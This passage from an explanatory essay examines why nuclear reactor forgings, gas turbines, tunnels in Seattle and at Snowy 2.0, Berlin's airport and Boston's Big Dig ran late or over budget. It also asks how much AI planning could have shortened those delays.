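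Heat treatment then hardens and toughens the forging. A common rule of thumb is an hour at full temperature for every 25 millimetres of thickness, so a 30-centimetre wall needs about twelve hours per cycle, plus the time to heat and cool it. Machining a section takes weeks. Welders then join the sections and line the inside with stainless steel. Each thick weld between sections takes seven or eight days with conventional equipment, according to Gandy and Albert in *Electron Beam Welding*.

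A manufacturer must also qualify its process by proving with tests that it produces sound steel throughout the part. Framatome started making its first qualification component for the EPR2 a year before the production forgings. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which buys its forgings from other firms, took about three years to make a vessel and hoped to cut that to two, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*.

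### Why there are so few presses

The same source lists the main forges for large reactors. A set is a vessel or the equivalent in other major components:

| Company | Country | Largest press (tonnes of force) | Largest ingot (tonnes) | Sets a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Steel Works | Japan | 14,000 | 650 | 12 |
| Shanghai Electric | China | 16,500 | 600 | 6 |
| China First Heavy Industries | China | 15,000 | 715 | 5 |
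| China Erzhong | China | 16,000 | 650 | 5 |
| Doosan | South Korea | 17,000 | 540 | About 5 |
| OMZ Izhora | Russia | 15,000 | 600 | At least 4 |

The numbers come from different years, and the association puts China's total at about ten sets, not the sixteen the table implies. World capacity is therefore probably around thirty sets a year, but a buyer can't choose freely among the forges. Doosan is the main supplier for the AP1000, according to S&P Global's *US DOE might finance long-lead nuclear reactor components for utility group* (2026). The twenty AP1000s under discussion in the United States would take about four years of Doosan's entire output.

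There are few of these forges partly because a press this size needs a steel mill beside it, so that the ingots arrive hot. The forge alone cannot keep the mill in business, as New Equipment Digest's *US cedes capability for largest nuclear forgings* points out.

The need to meet nuclear standards further limits the choice of suppliers. In *DOE NP2010 Nuclear Power Plant Construction Infrastructure Assessment*, D'Olier, Bubb and colleagues (2005) found six companies that could together build more than six reactor vessels a year, but all six depended on Japan Steel Works for the largest steel rings. Other forges could make rings of that size, but not yet to nuclear standards. D'Olier and colleagues warned that the shortage could add two to three years to the time a buyer had to allow.

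Forge owners also remember losing money. Japan Steel Works' orders fell sharply after a new German government promised in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, and the company made losses for three years running. By 2008 demand had returned, and utilities were making down payments of $100 million for parts they would not need for years. The company spent about $840 million to raise its capacity from four sets a year to twelve by early 2011. After the Fukushima accident that March, it expected orders to fill only 70% of the enlarged works.

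### The carbon in Flamanville's vessel

Areva's forge at Le Creusot made the domes that close the top and bottom of Flamanville 3's reactor vessel. As a large ingot solidifies, carbon collects in the steel that solidifies last, and steel with too much carbon is less tough. French rules set a reference value of 60 joules for the energy the vessel's steel should absorb in an impact test at 0°C. In 2014 Areva tested a similar dome and found carbon-rich zones that fell short of that value.

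The French nuclear safety authority announced the problem in April 2015. According to the Cour des comptes, the authority's president wrote to Areva that December, criticising the misjudgement of a known metallurgical risk and saying that EDF had not chosen the best technique. Areva had lacked the test result partly because of a planning error, since it could have made and tested a trial dome much earlier.

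EDF's staff thought it was too late to replace the domes. The authority could approve them only because a new French rule allowed exceptions for equipment that failed some requirements. It did so in October 2018, on condition that EDF test how the steel aged and inspect the vessel during operation. Nobody had a proven way to inspect the lid beneath the equipment on top of it, so the authority let EDF use it only until the end of 2024. It chose that date to allow time to make a new lid, which implies that this single part takes about six years to make. EDF later moved the replacement to the 2026 shutdown.

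The authority also ordered a check of every part that Le Creusot had forged for Flamanville. The forge stopped operating in December 2015. A wider review identified about 6,000 manufacturing records, 3,854 of them for forgings already installed, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome forge raises replacement parts production*. In 2019 Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the records of 20 parts made for Flamanville, with suspected offences that included using falsified documents.

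The vessel probably added little to Flamanville's delay, although its approval came three and a half years after the announcement. When the authority approved it, EDF still expected to load fuel in late 2019, and the steam-line welds then delayed the reactor for much longer. AI could have searched the records for inconsistencies in days, but somebody still had to make a dome and cut it up to find out how tough the steel was.

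### Waiting time and fabrication time

Suppose a factory finishes ten units a year, has forty on order, and needs three months to make each one. A new order goes to the back of the queue and takes about four years to arrive, although the work fills only the last three months:

waiting time ≈ units on order ÷ units finished per year

If better tools halve the fabrication time but the factory still finishes ten units a year, the new customer saves six weeks. If the tools let the factory finish twenty a year, the wait falls to two years. So faster work shortens the queue only if it speeds up the step that limits output. For example, faster welding at the six vessel makers in 2005 would not have produced more steel rings.

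Suppose a buyer with excellent AI planning moves up 35 places in the queue. Its unit arrives three and a half years sooner, but each of the 35 customers it passed waits about five weeks longer, and those delays also add up to three and a half years. Unless somebody cancels, only new capacity, a substitute or a redesign will shorten the average wait.

Changing the order of delivery can still help. In 2008 the Texas power company NRG had reserved forgings for two reactors and then put its licence application on hold, and V.C. Summer later received equipment too early. If all the buyers planned together, they could pass such delivery slots to projects that are ready for them, provided the slots' owners agreed.

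A single buyer can also order components earlier, as EDF did for the EPR2, so that the wait for them overlaps with design and licensing. But the buyer then commits money to a project that may never go ahead.

In 2026 an American developer put the lead time for large reactor vessels and steam generators at 42 to 54 months, S&P Global reported. If a vessel takes three years to make, as it did at Mitsubishi, the other 6 to 18 months are spent waiting. This split is rough because parts also wait for machines during those three years.

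### Gas turbines and transformers

Queues for gas turbines are now as long, partly because data centres need so much electricity. In July 2026 the American manufacturer GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Jaffe (2026) reported backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts at Mitsubishi. Siemens Energy quoted lead times of three years or more.

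In one quarter, GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of gas turbines and signed orders and reservations for another 20. If it kept shipping at that rate, it would take almost ten years to work through its backlog. It was aiming to reach a capacity of 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, which would cut that to about six years.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* recounts that manufacturers built many new turbine factories in the early 2000s, and demand then collapsed. That experience made them slow to expand again. In October 2025 GE Vernova still saw no justification for going beyond 20 gigawatts a year, according to Utility Dive. By September 2026 its chief executive was saying the company would accelerate its capacity additions by 50% that year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*.

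Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and the grid, have also been scarce. By the mid-2020s buyers commonly waited two years or more for one. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50%, but only by 2030 (Penrod 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Manufacturers build many of these transformers to each utility's own specification. AI could help utilities agree on common designs, which would let factories repeat the same work and let one utility take over another's order.

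The worked example shows why a manufacturer may prefer a backlog to a new factory. Suppose customers keep ordering ten units a year, and the owner opens a second production line after three years, doubling output to twenty. The backlog then shrinks by ten units a year and disappears in year seven, after which half the capacity stands idle. Rapid growth in orders would keep both lines busy, but the owner has to invest before knowing whether orders will grow.

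This reluctance is a human decision that money can change. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that the three big turbine makers expected about $100 billion from turbine sales over five years, while investing about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If data-centre owners paid twice as much for the turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so the owners might well accept the higher price, though ordinary utilities would find it harder to match.

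Governments can take on some of the risk too. In June 2026 the US Department of Energy conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans for long-lead parts for up to ten reactors. ConstructConnect reported that the department expected the reactors to open up to three years sooner if the projects met its conditions. Under the plan S&P Global described, special companies would buy the parts and hand them to utilities once the utilities decided to build.

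### Could AI design around the part?

Designers have avoided heavy forgings before. Canada had no suitable press, so it developed a reactor that did not need one, as Whitton explains in *Start the Presses*. In 2008 Areva considered changing the EPR so that the largest vessel part would need a 350-tonne ingot instead of one weighing more than 500 tonnes. After investing about $155 million, it could then have made the ingot itself. Another option was to weld two smaller forgings together, which is an established method but gives operators more welds to inspect throughout the vessel's life.

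AI planning could develop such alternatives quickly and compare far more of them. It could also improve factory work. Engineers at the Nuclear AMRC, a British research centre, used software to find better cutting paths. This reduced rough-milling time by 41%, which could save weeks on a full-sized vessel section. They still ran cutting trials to confirm the result.

New manufacturing processes take years to prove. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, began working on electron beam welding for thick nuclear parts in 2017. Its researchers have since welded all the way around a test component 1.8 metres across. The weld took 47 minutes, and the whole job took less than a day including setup. The first American machine for welding heavy nuclear parts this way was due to start on vessel rings in 2026. On a vessel with five thick welds, the method would save about five weeks. AI might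 have shortened the nine years of development by choosing better experiments, but engineers would still have had to weld and test thick steel, and regulators would have had to accept the results.

Gas turbines are easier to replace, since a data centre can run on solar power and batteries. But it would need four to seven gigawatts of panels for each gigawatt of demand, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, and installing them could take from a few thousand to 30,000 workers.

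### Could AI speed up the factories?

Some forge expansions were fairly quick even without AI. World Nuclear News' *New press for nuclear market* reported that the German firm Saarschmiede built a 12,000-tonne press in two years and that it could handle every part of an AP1000. Westinghouse, however, considered 15,000 tonnes the minimum for the largest parts. Atomic Insights' *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing* argued that the shortage would soon end because so many companies were expanding. Capacity grew quickly, but demand fell after Fukushima, so nobody learned whether the new capacity would have been enough.

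Sheffield Forgemasters, a British firm, planned a 15,000-tonne press with Westinghouse but lost a loan that better engineering would not have replaced. The plan failed in 2010 when the British government withdrew the $125 million loan, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Saarschmiede facility to enable production of large nuclear reactor pressure vessels*.

AI could speed up the design of a new forge, find suppliers and prepare permit applications. Builders would still have to lay foundations, wait for the press and furnaces, and install them. The new crew would then cast trial ingots, let them cool, forge and heat-treat them, and cut them up for testing. If a part failed its tests, the crew would have to repeat much of that sequence. Some tests of how the steel ages also require heating it for a long time.

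In the worked example, opening the second line after two years instead of three would clear the backlog in year six instead of year seven. Opening two new lines after two years would clear it in year four, but the owner would then have three times the capacity it needed unless orders had grown.

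## Tunnels and unknown ground in Seattle and at Snowy 2.0

Tunnel builders have to choose a route, a machine and a price after examining only a tiny part of the ground. In Seattle and at Snowy 2.0, an Australian hydroelectric project, boring machines got stuck soon after they started, and each lost a year or more. The parties then argued about how much the ground had contributed to the problems.

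### What engineers know before they dig

Engineers first study geological maps and records of nearby excavations. They then drill boreholes and test cores of soil or rock for properties such as strength. Geophysical surveys fill some of the gaps between holes. In a seismic survey, for example, a crew sends vibrations into the ground and times their arrival at a line of sensors. Vibrations travel faster through hard rock than through loose soil, so the crew can tell roughly where the two meet, but can rarely detect a single boulder.

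Geologists interpolate between boreholes. If two neighbouring holes both reach granite at 30 metres, the geologists' drawing will usually show granite at that depth everywhere between them. That is often right, but a buried river channel could run between the holes without touching either.

Suppose engineers drill a hole 10 centimetres wide every 100 metres along the route of a tunnel 10 metres in diameter. For every 100 metres of tunnel, the hole samples about 0.08 of the 7,850 cubic metres of ground that the tunnelling machine will remove, or about one part in 100,000. The holes can still be good at finding large features. They have an even chance of hitting a band of crushed rock 50 metres wide that crosses the route at right angles, but only about a one in 300 chance of hitting a boulder two metres across in the machine's path.

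The owner and contractor also have to agree on who pays for surprises. Many contracts settle this with a geotechnical baseline report, which describes the ground bidders should assume. The contractor bears the risk of ground that matches the description or is better, and the owner bears the risk of anything worse, according to the National Academies' *Literature Review*, part of an American study of ground-related claims. If the report predicts twenty boulders and the machine hits thirty-five, the contractor can claim for the other fifteen. The contractual term for such a surprise is a differing site condition.

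### The stoppage in Seattle

An earthquake in 2001 damaged the viaduct that carried State Route 99 through Seattle. The Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT) hired Seattle Tunnel Partners, a joint venture of two construction firms, to design and build a replacement tunnel for $1.35 billion. The contractor ordered a boring machine 17 metres in diameter from Hitachi Zosen of Japan and launched it on 30 July 2013. According to Tunnels and Tunnelling, the contractor expected to bore the nearly two-mile tunnel in 14 months.

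On 4 December, after about 300 metres, the machine hit the steel casing of a well that WSDOT had installed in 2002 to test groundwater. The casing was 20 centimetres wide, with walls about a centimetre thick. The next day the crew took two boulders and two pieces of steel off the conveyor belt, as appeal judge Cruser recounted in *Washington State Department of Transportation v. Seattle Tunnel Partners* (2022). The machine overheated, and in February 2014 the manufacturer told the contractor to stop digging. The Peninsula Daily News reported damage that included cracked main gears and broken bearing seals.

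To reach the machine, the contractor dug a shaft 24 metres wide and 37 metres deep, according to Construction Dive. The contractor lifted the cutterhead to the surface, rebuilt it and lowered it back. Tunnelling resumed around the end of 2015, and the machine broke through in April 2017. The tunnelling took about 44 months instead of 14, and the machine was stopped for about 24 of the 30 extra months.

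Each party blamed a cause that would make someone else pay. The contractor blamed the well casing and at one point claimed $642 million from the state. WSDOT blamed operator error or a design defect, according to Claims Journal's *Appellate Court Revives Lawsuit Over Tunnel Boring Machine Damage* (2021). WSDOT's law firm, Stoel Rives (2020), argued that the contractor had itself used the well twice and that such a small pipe could not have damaged such a large machine. The trade magazine ENR reported that one insurer refused to pay because it considered the machine under-designed and poorly lubricated.

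The paperwork was ambiguous too. The baseline report did not mention the steel casing. A 2003 supplement did, and a consultant to the contractor had received it by email, but it was not part of the contract. In 2015 a board of three tunnelling experts found that the contract documents identified the casing without indicating that it was steel, according to Equipment World. The contractor took this as support for its claim. The board gave no opinion on how much damage the casing had done.

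In 2019 a jury decided that the casing was not a differing site condition and awarded the state $57.2 million for late completion. After the state's supreme court declined to hear a final appeal, WSDOT put the sum at about $77 million with interest. ENR reported that the contractor admitted during the case that it had known about the well and forgotten to deal with it before tunnelling.

The verdict did not establish what broke the machine. The jurors rejected the claim about the casing, so under their instructions they skipped the question of what had caused the delay. The contractor had lost most of the casing fragments, both boulders and a manager's work journal. As a penalty, the trial judge told the jury to infer that the boulders had damaged the cutting tools and that the lost casing fragments had not. Because the judge imposed that inference as a penalty, engineers can't treat it as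 a finding about the machine.

If the pipe damaged the machine, AI planning could have saved up to two years. A system that read every document and plotted every well along the route would have flagged the pipe, and a crew could have removed it before the machine arrived. If the machine was too weak or badly operated, design checks or closer monitoring might have helped, though perhaps only a full-scale test would have exposed the weakness. The boulders should not have been a complete surprise, because the baseline report listed boulders among the likely obstacles. Whichever explanation is right, little of the delay came from ground conditions that nobody could have known about.

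### Florence at Snowy 2.0

Snowy 2.0 will pump water uphill when electricity is plentiful and release it through turbines when electricity is scarce. Its 27 kilometres of tunnels will connect two reservoirs in New South Wales through an underground power station. The owner, Snowy Hydro, belongs to the Australian government. Its cost estimates and opening dates have changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Cost (A$ billion) | Expected opening |
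|---|---|---|
| March 2017, announcement | 2 | 2021 |
| December 2017, feasibility study | 3.8–4.5 | – |
| December 2018, decision to build | 6.1 | 2026–27, under the main contract |
| August 2023, revised contract | 12 | December 2028 |
| October 2026, cost review | 22.2–25 | Late 2029 |

The figures come from two Australian National Audit Office reports, *Delivery of Snowy 2.0* (2026) and an earlier one, and from Xinhua's *Australia's largest renewable energy project to face 12-fold increase in cost* (2026). The twelvefold increase in Xinhua's headline is relative to the 2017 announcement. The overrun is between 264% and 310% relative to the estimate when the decision to build was made, without adjusting for inflation.

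The longest tunnel, about 17 kilometres, will carry water down from the upper reservoir. A boring machine called Florence had dug only about 150 metres of it when the ground above sank in December 2022. The hole was 9 metres deep and about 30 metres above the machine, according to ENR's *Sinking Ground Slows $5.4B Australia Tunnel Boring Project*. Florence stayed in the soft ground for about a year, then stopped for another seven weeks in hard rock in 2024, according to WattClarity's *A tale of two mega-projects*. Florence was originally meant to bore the whole tunnel, but the owner and contractor added another machine to get through an 850-metre fault zone, as Tunnels and Tunnelling reported. They commissioned the added machine in February 2026.

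*Catch-22* (Hannam, 2026) reports that the initial survey of this tunnel used only 22 boreholes and left one gap of 1.75 kilometres. The holes were roughly 770 metres apart on average, and the longest gap was twice the length of the fault zone. The figures came from the contractors, who benefit if people blame the survey. The planners wanted to know much more about the site of the power station. No existing tunnel in the area passed through the same rock formation, so *About the Exploratory Works* argued for digging an exploratory tunnel there first.

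Even a perfect survey would not have prevented all the trouble. The contractor, a joint venture led by the Italian firm Webuild, considered itself significantly over budget by February 2022, ten months before the ground sank. The contractor blamed COVID-19, while Snowy Hydro's project team blamed poor planning and execution. By November 2022, still before the collapse, Snowy Hydro had recorded 47 open claims and four notices of further claims, totalling A$2.35 billion and 664 days. Their causes included geology, disagreements over design, and poor coordination between the civil and electrical contractors. The 2026 review attributed the latest cost increase to the price of labour and materials and to unexpected problems in a key tunnel.

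A more realistic forecast had been available for years. In April 2023 a report to a committee of Snowy Hydro's board put completion at September 2029 unless the project could make up lost time. That August the company announced a completion date of December 2028, assuming that a new contract would raise productivity. Snowy Hydro still held to 2028 in *Cost Reassessment Underway for On-Schedule Snowy 2.0* (2025). In June 2026 the Audit Office found that the productivity gains were proving hard to achieve and that the project still had no agreed baseline schedule. An AI forecast of late 2029 would have given the board little new information.

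### Does more drilling prevent overruns?

The National Academies' review describes two main studies of whether site investigation is worth its cost. In one, the consultancies Mott MacDonald and Soil Mechanics examined 58 British transport projects in 1994. Three-quarters of the projects exceeded the contract price by more than 10%, and ground conditions caused about half of the overruns. On average, owners had spent 1% of the contract price on site investigation. The direct cost of dealing with bad ground was another 3%, and the resulting delay and disruption cost 5%.

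According to the study, owners would have had to pay most of the 3% anyway, because soft soil needs treatment no matter when somebody finds it. The 5% was avoidable, because a crew that expects soft soil can bring the right equipment. Doubling the spending on investigation would more than pay for itself if it prevented even a quarter of that 5%.

The other study, by the US National Committee on Tunneling Technology in 1984, covered 87 tunnels but had usable exploration data for only 36. Engineers' cost estimates were more reliable where owners had explored the ground more. The committee recommended drilling 1.5 metres of borehole for every metre of tunnel, which it expected to add up to about 3% of the construction cost. If each hole is 60 metres deep, this requires one hole every 40 metres along the tunnel. Snowy 2.0's longest tunnel would have needed about 25 kilometres of drilling, so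 its 22 holes would have had to be almost 1.2 kilometres deep on average.

Neither study shows how much of the difference the drilling caused. Results varied widely in both, and many British projects with little investigation had only small overruns. Owners probably drill more where they expect trouble, which would make drilling look less useful than it is, though careful owners may also manage the rest of the project better, which would have the opposite effect. In the British study, too low a bid from the contractor would have inflated both the overrun and the share spent on investigation, since both were percentages of the contract price. Agencies' own records help little because they often assign a single reason to each incident, and National Academies researchers found that ground conditions were not always among the options.

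More information can also lead to more disputes. The engineer J. P. Gould pointed out in 1995 that extra boreholes reduce the risk of a complete surprise but give the contractor more data to compare with the actual ground, "offering a larger target to an aggrieved contractor". A contractor with AI could check every metre of tunnel against every borehole record for discrepancies.

### What AI could learn about the ground

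AI could make better use of the same number of boreholes. It could combine old well records, maps and seismic surveys into thousands of possible models of the ground. Engineers would then drill where the models differed and where the findings would change the route or the choice of tunnelling machine. At Snowy 2.0, spacing the 22 holes evenly would have kept every gap to about 800 metres, though steep or inaccessible land may have prevented that.

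Analysis cannot locate a boulder that has left no trace in any measurement. If boreholes and nearby excavations suggest about twenty boulders per kilometre, AI can estimate the chance of hitting one in the next 50 metres, but not where it is. That estimate still helps engineers choose a machine with strong enough cutters.

Once digging starts, the machine's sensors provide much more data, including the force needed to turn the cutterhead, the temperature of the bearings and the amount of soil on the conveyor. If the machine removes much more soil than the tunnel's volume, a cavity may be forming overhead. An AI system monitoring these readings could alert the crew within minutes to stop or change the pressure. It could also recommend drilling a probe hole ahead of the machine, although the machine may have to pause during the drilling.

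After a breakdown, AI could speed up the diagnosis and the design of the repair. In Seattle, crews would still have had to dig the shaft, lift out the cutterhead and rebuild it. At Snowy 2.0, more than three years passed between the collapse and the commissioning of the extra machine. With a better model of the fault zone, the owner might have ordered that machine much earlier, perhaps before Florence started.

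Drilling before the contract takes time too. Crews need rigs, access tracks and permission from landowners, and in a city they may have to close streets. Half of the 36 American state transport agencies in a 2015 survey had cut back exploration over the previous decade. One explained that it drilled less on each project because it now hired outside drillers, who cost more.

The savings can be large on a project like Snowy 2.0, which was costing A$100–150 million a month in mid-2023. If A$40 million of that depended on how long the project lasted rather than on how much work crews did, saving one month would have paid for 40 extra boreholes at A$1 million each, nearly tripling the number on the longest tunnel. AI could have done that calculation in 2018, but the government had announced a 2021 opening and would have had to accept a later start.

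A fixed price can also make an owner think that the contractor bears the risk of difficult ground. Snowy Hydro's original contract was fixed-price, but in 2023 the company supplying the turbines threatened to abandon the work unless the terms changed. Snowy Hydro then took on most of the cost risk.

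## Berlin Brandenburg Airport and Boston's Big Dig

Berlin's new airport, which opened nine years late, and Boston's Big Dig, which replaced an elevated highway with tunnels, are strong cases for the view that better planning would have helped. Tunnel builders often lack facts that are hidden underground, but on these two projects somebody often already had the missing facts.

### An airport in dozens of contracts

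The states of Berlin and Brandenburg and the German federal government own the airport company, Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg (FBB). When FBB began building in September 2006, it expected to open the airport in October 2011 for about €2 billion. The airport opened on 31 October 2020 and cost about €6 billion, an overrun of about 200% without adjusting for inflation.

FBB first looked for a general contractor to build the whole terminal. In 2007 it rejected the bids as too expensive and split the work into dozens of contracts, which it would coordinate together with pg bbi, the consortium that designed the terminal. Forty contractors make 780 pairs, and the two contractors in any pair might need the same space or have to wait for each other. Subcontractors would have had just as many chances to clash, but a general contractor working for a fixed price would have paid for many of the clashes.

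FBB's managers also kept changing the terminal during construction, for example by adding shops and a gate for the double-decker Airbus A380. It is hard to say how much the building grew. Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg's annual report for 2011, *Geschäftsbericht 2011* (2012), gives the terminal's floor area as 280,000 square metres, and its *Geschäftsbericht 2014* gives 360,000. But both reports list the same length, width, height and roof area, so some of the difference may come from how the company counted floor area.

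### Smoke in the basement

When a detector senses smoke in a terminal, a control system has to open the dampers (flaps in the ducts) in that part of the building, close others, start the right fans and let in fresh air. Berlin's designers routed smoke down through the basements. Because hot smoke rises, the fans had to force it downward, through ducts that shared limited space with pipes and cables.

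Suppose such a terminal has 50 smoke zones and 1,000 dampers and fans. The control system needs 50,000 settings, because each device needs one for a fire in each zone. Then the owner adds a row of shops that splits one zone in two. The new zone needs its own detectors and dampers, and perhaps a larger duct. The duct takes up space meant for cables, so electricians reroute them. Programmers add 1,000 settings and check that the fans can still serve the neighbouring zones. Fire engineers revise the safety case, the building authority reviews it, and inspectors repeat tests that the old layout had passed. If the ducts are already up, crews also have to tear out finished work.

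In *Mehrkosten und Probleme wegen Rauchabzugsanlage durch den Keller des BER-Terminals* (Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin), an answer to a question in the state parliament, Berlin's government wrote that the airport company, FBB, had approved routing smoke extraction through the terminal's basement after weighing the technical merits and cost. It said that later revisions to the plans and changes on site had made the system more complex and expensive. Berlin part-owns FBB, so its government had a reason to defend the original choice. The basement route was probably hard to build even without the changes.

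### The cancelled opening

FBB had already postponed the opening once, in 2010. On 8 May 2012 it cancelled the new date, 3 June. Opposition members of the federal parliament complained in Deutscher Bundestag's *Aufklärung der Verantwortlichkeiten und Kostenrisiken durch die verschobene Eröffnung des Berliner Flughafens* (2012) that the cancellation had caused financial, organisational and legal problems. Management had known for months that the smoke system was in trouble. According to FBB's answers to the Bundestag, pg bbi had proposed in January to make up for lost time with a semi-automatic system, which staff would partly operate by hand, and had told management immediately. The building authority did not approve the arrangement.

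FBB then dismissed pg bbi, which had designed the terminal and coordinated the site. This left FBB with a building that looked nearly finished but no reliable record of what was in it. By 2013 the list of defects had tens of thousands of entries, many of them minor. The cancelled opening came 69 months after construction started, and the airport opened 101 months after that.

Brandenburg's audit court, the Landesrechnungshof, examined the state's role as a part-owner of the airport company FBB in *Prüfung der Betätigung des Landes Brandenburg als Gesellschafter der Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg* (2015). According to the auditors, FBB had set aside objections to its programme for protecting residents from daytime noise. The programme conflicted with a 2006 court ruling, and FBB knew that the planning authority objected too. The auditors thought this could have endangered the opening, although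 another court found in June 2012 that it would not have caused a delay. The owners' oversight also had gaps. Interim reporting on the project lapsed after June 2011, a year before the planned opening. Brandenburg's finance ministry said that separate monitoring had replaced it, but the auditors concluded that it had not. Their findings were provisional because the ministry had not yet had a chance to comment on them.

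AI planning could have kept one current model of the terminal and estimated the delay from each change before managers approved it. After 2012, AI could have compared the surviving drawings, but someone would still have had to open the ceilings and look inside. Even a realistic plan then took 34 months to carry out. In December 2017, FBB chose October 2020 as the opening date, which it met. Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg's *Geschäftsbericht 2018* describes how the company worked with outside experts on the schedule. Part of the wait was for contractors who depended on each other. Corporate Travel Community's *Was ist denn hier los* (2018) reported that one company's safety system was late and that another company's control system could not be installed until the safety system worked.

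### What Boston's extra money paid for

The Big Dig put Boston's main highway underground, extended another highway to the airport through a tunnel under the harbour, and added a bridge. In 1985, when federal officials approved the environmental study, the estimate was $2.6 billion in 1982 prices, with completion expected in 1998. By 2002 the estimate was $14.6 billion, with completion expected in 2005, according to the National Academies' *Completing the "Big Dig"* (2003). Builders finished in 2007 at a final cost of about $14.8 billion, excluding interest.

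The project's managers explained the growth up to 2002 roughly as follows:

| Component | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2.6 |
| Inflation | 6.5 |
| Added scope, and measures to protect residents, traffic and the environment | 3.4 |
| Efforts to keep to the schedule | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 1.7 |
| Estimate in 2002 | 14.6 |

In 1982 prices, the Big Dig's cost rose from $2.6 billion to $8.0 billion, an overrun of about 210%. The managers had an interest in attributing the growth to inflation and added scope, and part of the inflation resulted from delay. But federal rules required the original estimate to exclude inflation, so that omission was not the managers' mistake.

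The added scope came largely from negotiation. According to the National Academies, neighbourhood, business and environmental groups won design changes, bypass roads and routes that avoided residential areas. Planners had identified the need for such measures in 1985 but left out their cost. A late decision on how to cross the Charles River delayed that part of the project by years. AI could have drawn up more alternatives for these negotiations, but people would still have had to agree on one.

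Changes to construction contracts are a better place to look for mistakes. By late 2002 the Big Dig had made 9,163 contract changes, worth $1.6 billion, according to the National Academies. The project's managers attributed 22% of that sum to site conditions, 20% to changes of scope and 16% to further design work, and left 28% unclassified. Even if avoidable mistakes had caused all these changes, they would account for only about 13% of the project's cost growth.

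### Drawings that did not fit together

To manage the project, the state hired B/PB, a joint venture of Parsons Brinckerhoff and Bechtel, the firm that later ran construction at Vogtle. B/PB prepared preliminary designs, other firms completed the design of each section, and builders then bid for the work. To save time, B/PB had builders start on early sections before designers had finished later ones.

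The early sections had complete structural designs, but systems that ran through the whole project came later and often forced changes. On one set of tunnels, B/PB sent the contractor 16 packages of revised drawings, which led to more than 1,800 questions about differences from site conditions, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Analysis of Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff's Reply to The Boston Globe's Investigative News Series* (2003). The managers believed that starting early had saved $3 for every $1 it cost. The National Academies' committee doubted this because it did not think they had counted the full cost of the changes.

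The most famous mistake involved a 19,600-seat arena. Builders broke ground for it in April 1993, but B/PB's preliminary drawings of October 1994 showed an empty area there, ready for utility lines. A newly hired engineer noticed in spring 1997, according to Lewis and Murphy (2003), in *Artery errors cost more than $1b*, the first part of the Boston Globe's series. The state highway department, which awarded the project's contracts, had itself granted the arena an easement (a right to use adjoining land) in 1993. Several other mistakes also involved information that somebody already had:

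| Mistake | Who had the information | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arena missing from the drawings | Highway department, arena's owners | $30,000 to $1 million, plus nearly $2 million to redesign a neighbouring building |
| Four-foot gap between two tunnel sections | The sections' designers | $307,000 |
| Plan to demolish a ramp, which endangered a rail line | Transit authority, which warned B/PB in 1994 | $250,000 |
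| Unsealed dam beside a tunnel excavation | B/PB field engineer, who reported it in 1999 | At least $41 million |

The $30,000 figure is B/PB's, and the others come from the Globe and the inspector general. B/PB also said that the contractor was responsible for the dam and that an independent consultant had not faulted B/PB. These examples may not be typical, because journalists chose them. Still, software could easily have found the gap, but the gap cost little. The dam's expensive leak came two years after the engineer's report, which B/PB already had.

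B/PB's position also made it harder to learn from mistakes. Bechtel argued in *A Disservice to the Truth* that B/PB was not responsible for the content of the final designs. But according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, B/PB's contract required it to review those designs and accept or reject them. B/PB was also supposed to identify errors for which the state could recover money, including its own. In six years the state recovered $30,000 out of about $83.5 million in changes under review. B/PB pointed out that the committee in charge had cleared it in all 15 cases considered, but B/PB also provided that committee's technical support.

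### Warnings about access and cost

Before construction began, the state inspector general reviewed 13 contracts for buildings such as toll plazas. He warned about late design changes and about contractors being unable to reach their sites while others were still working there. The contracts later grew by $125 million, or 40%, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *A Big Dig Cost Recovery Referral* (2003). B/PB replied to the warning about one contract that it was already managing access carefully. That contract's cost then rose by nearly $8 million, including $4.7 million because of access problems and revised milestones.

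The inspector general linked $24.8 million of increases to his warnings, but that sum includes office renovations and work that managers had moved from other contracts. Access problems and design changes during construction accounted for $10.7 million, or about 3% of the original value of the 13 contracts. He examined only a sample of the changes, so the true figure could be higher.

State officials also had a good cost forecast. In November 1994 Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff predicted $13.79 billion, about 7% below the final cost, while officials were telling the public $8 billion. *A History of Central Artery/Tunnel Project Finances 1994* (2001), by the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, reports that Bechtel's president flew to Boston the following month to make sure the governor heard the higher figure. State managers then had staff keep the figure at $8 billion by excluding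 costs and using accounting assumptions, which would be strategic misrepresentation.

In late 1999, before a bond sale, Big Dig officials listed the pros and cons of disclosing a further overrun of more than a billion dollars. The cons included "brutal press scrutiny", and the officials did not disclose the overrun until February 2000. The inspector general wanted the federal government to lift its limit on funding, so he had a reason to stress that federal officials had known about the accounting. But he based much of his account on the project's own records. A more accurate forecast from AI would have made little difference unless legislators and bond buyers had seen it.

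### The ceiling collapse

On 10 July 2006, about 26 tons of concrete ceiling and fittings fell onto a car in the tunnel leading to Boston's airport and killed a passenger. NTSB's *Ceiling Collapse in the Interstate 90 Connector Tunnel* (2007) attributes the collapse to the fast-setting epoxy that crews had used to glue the ceiling's steel support rods into the tunnel roof. Epoxy behaves like a hard solid under a brief load, but under a constant load its molecules can slide past one another, a process called creep, until the rod comes loose.

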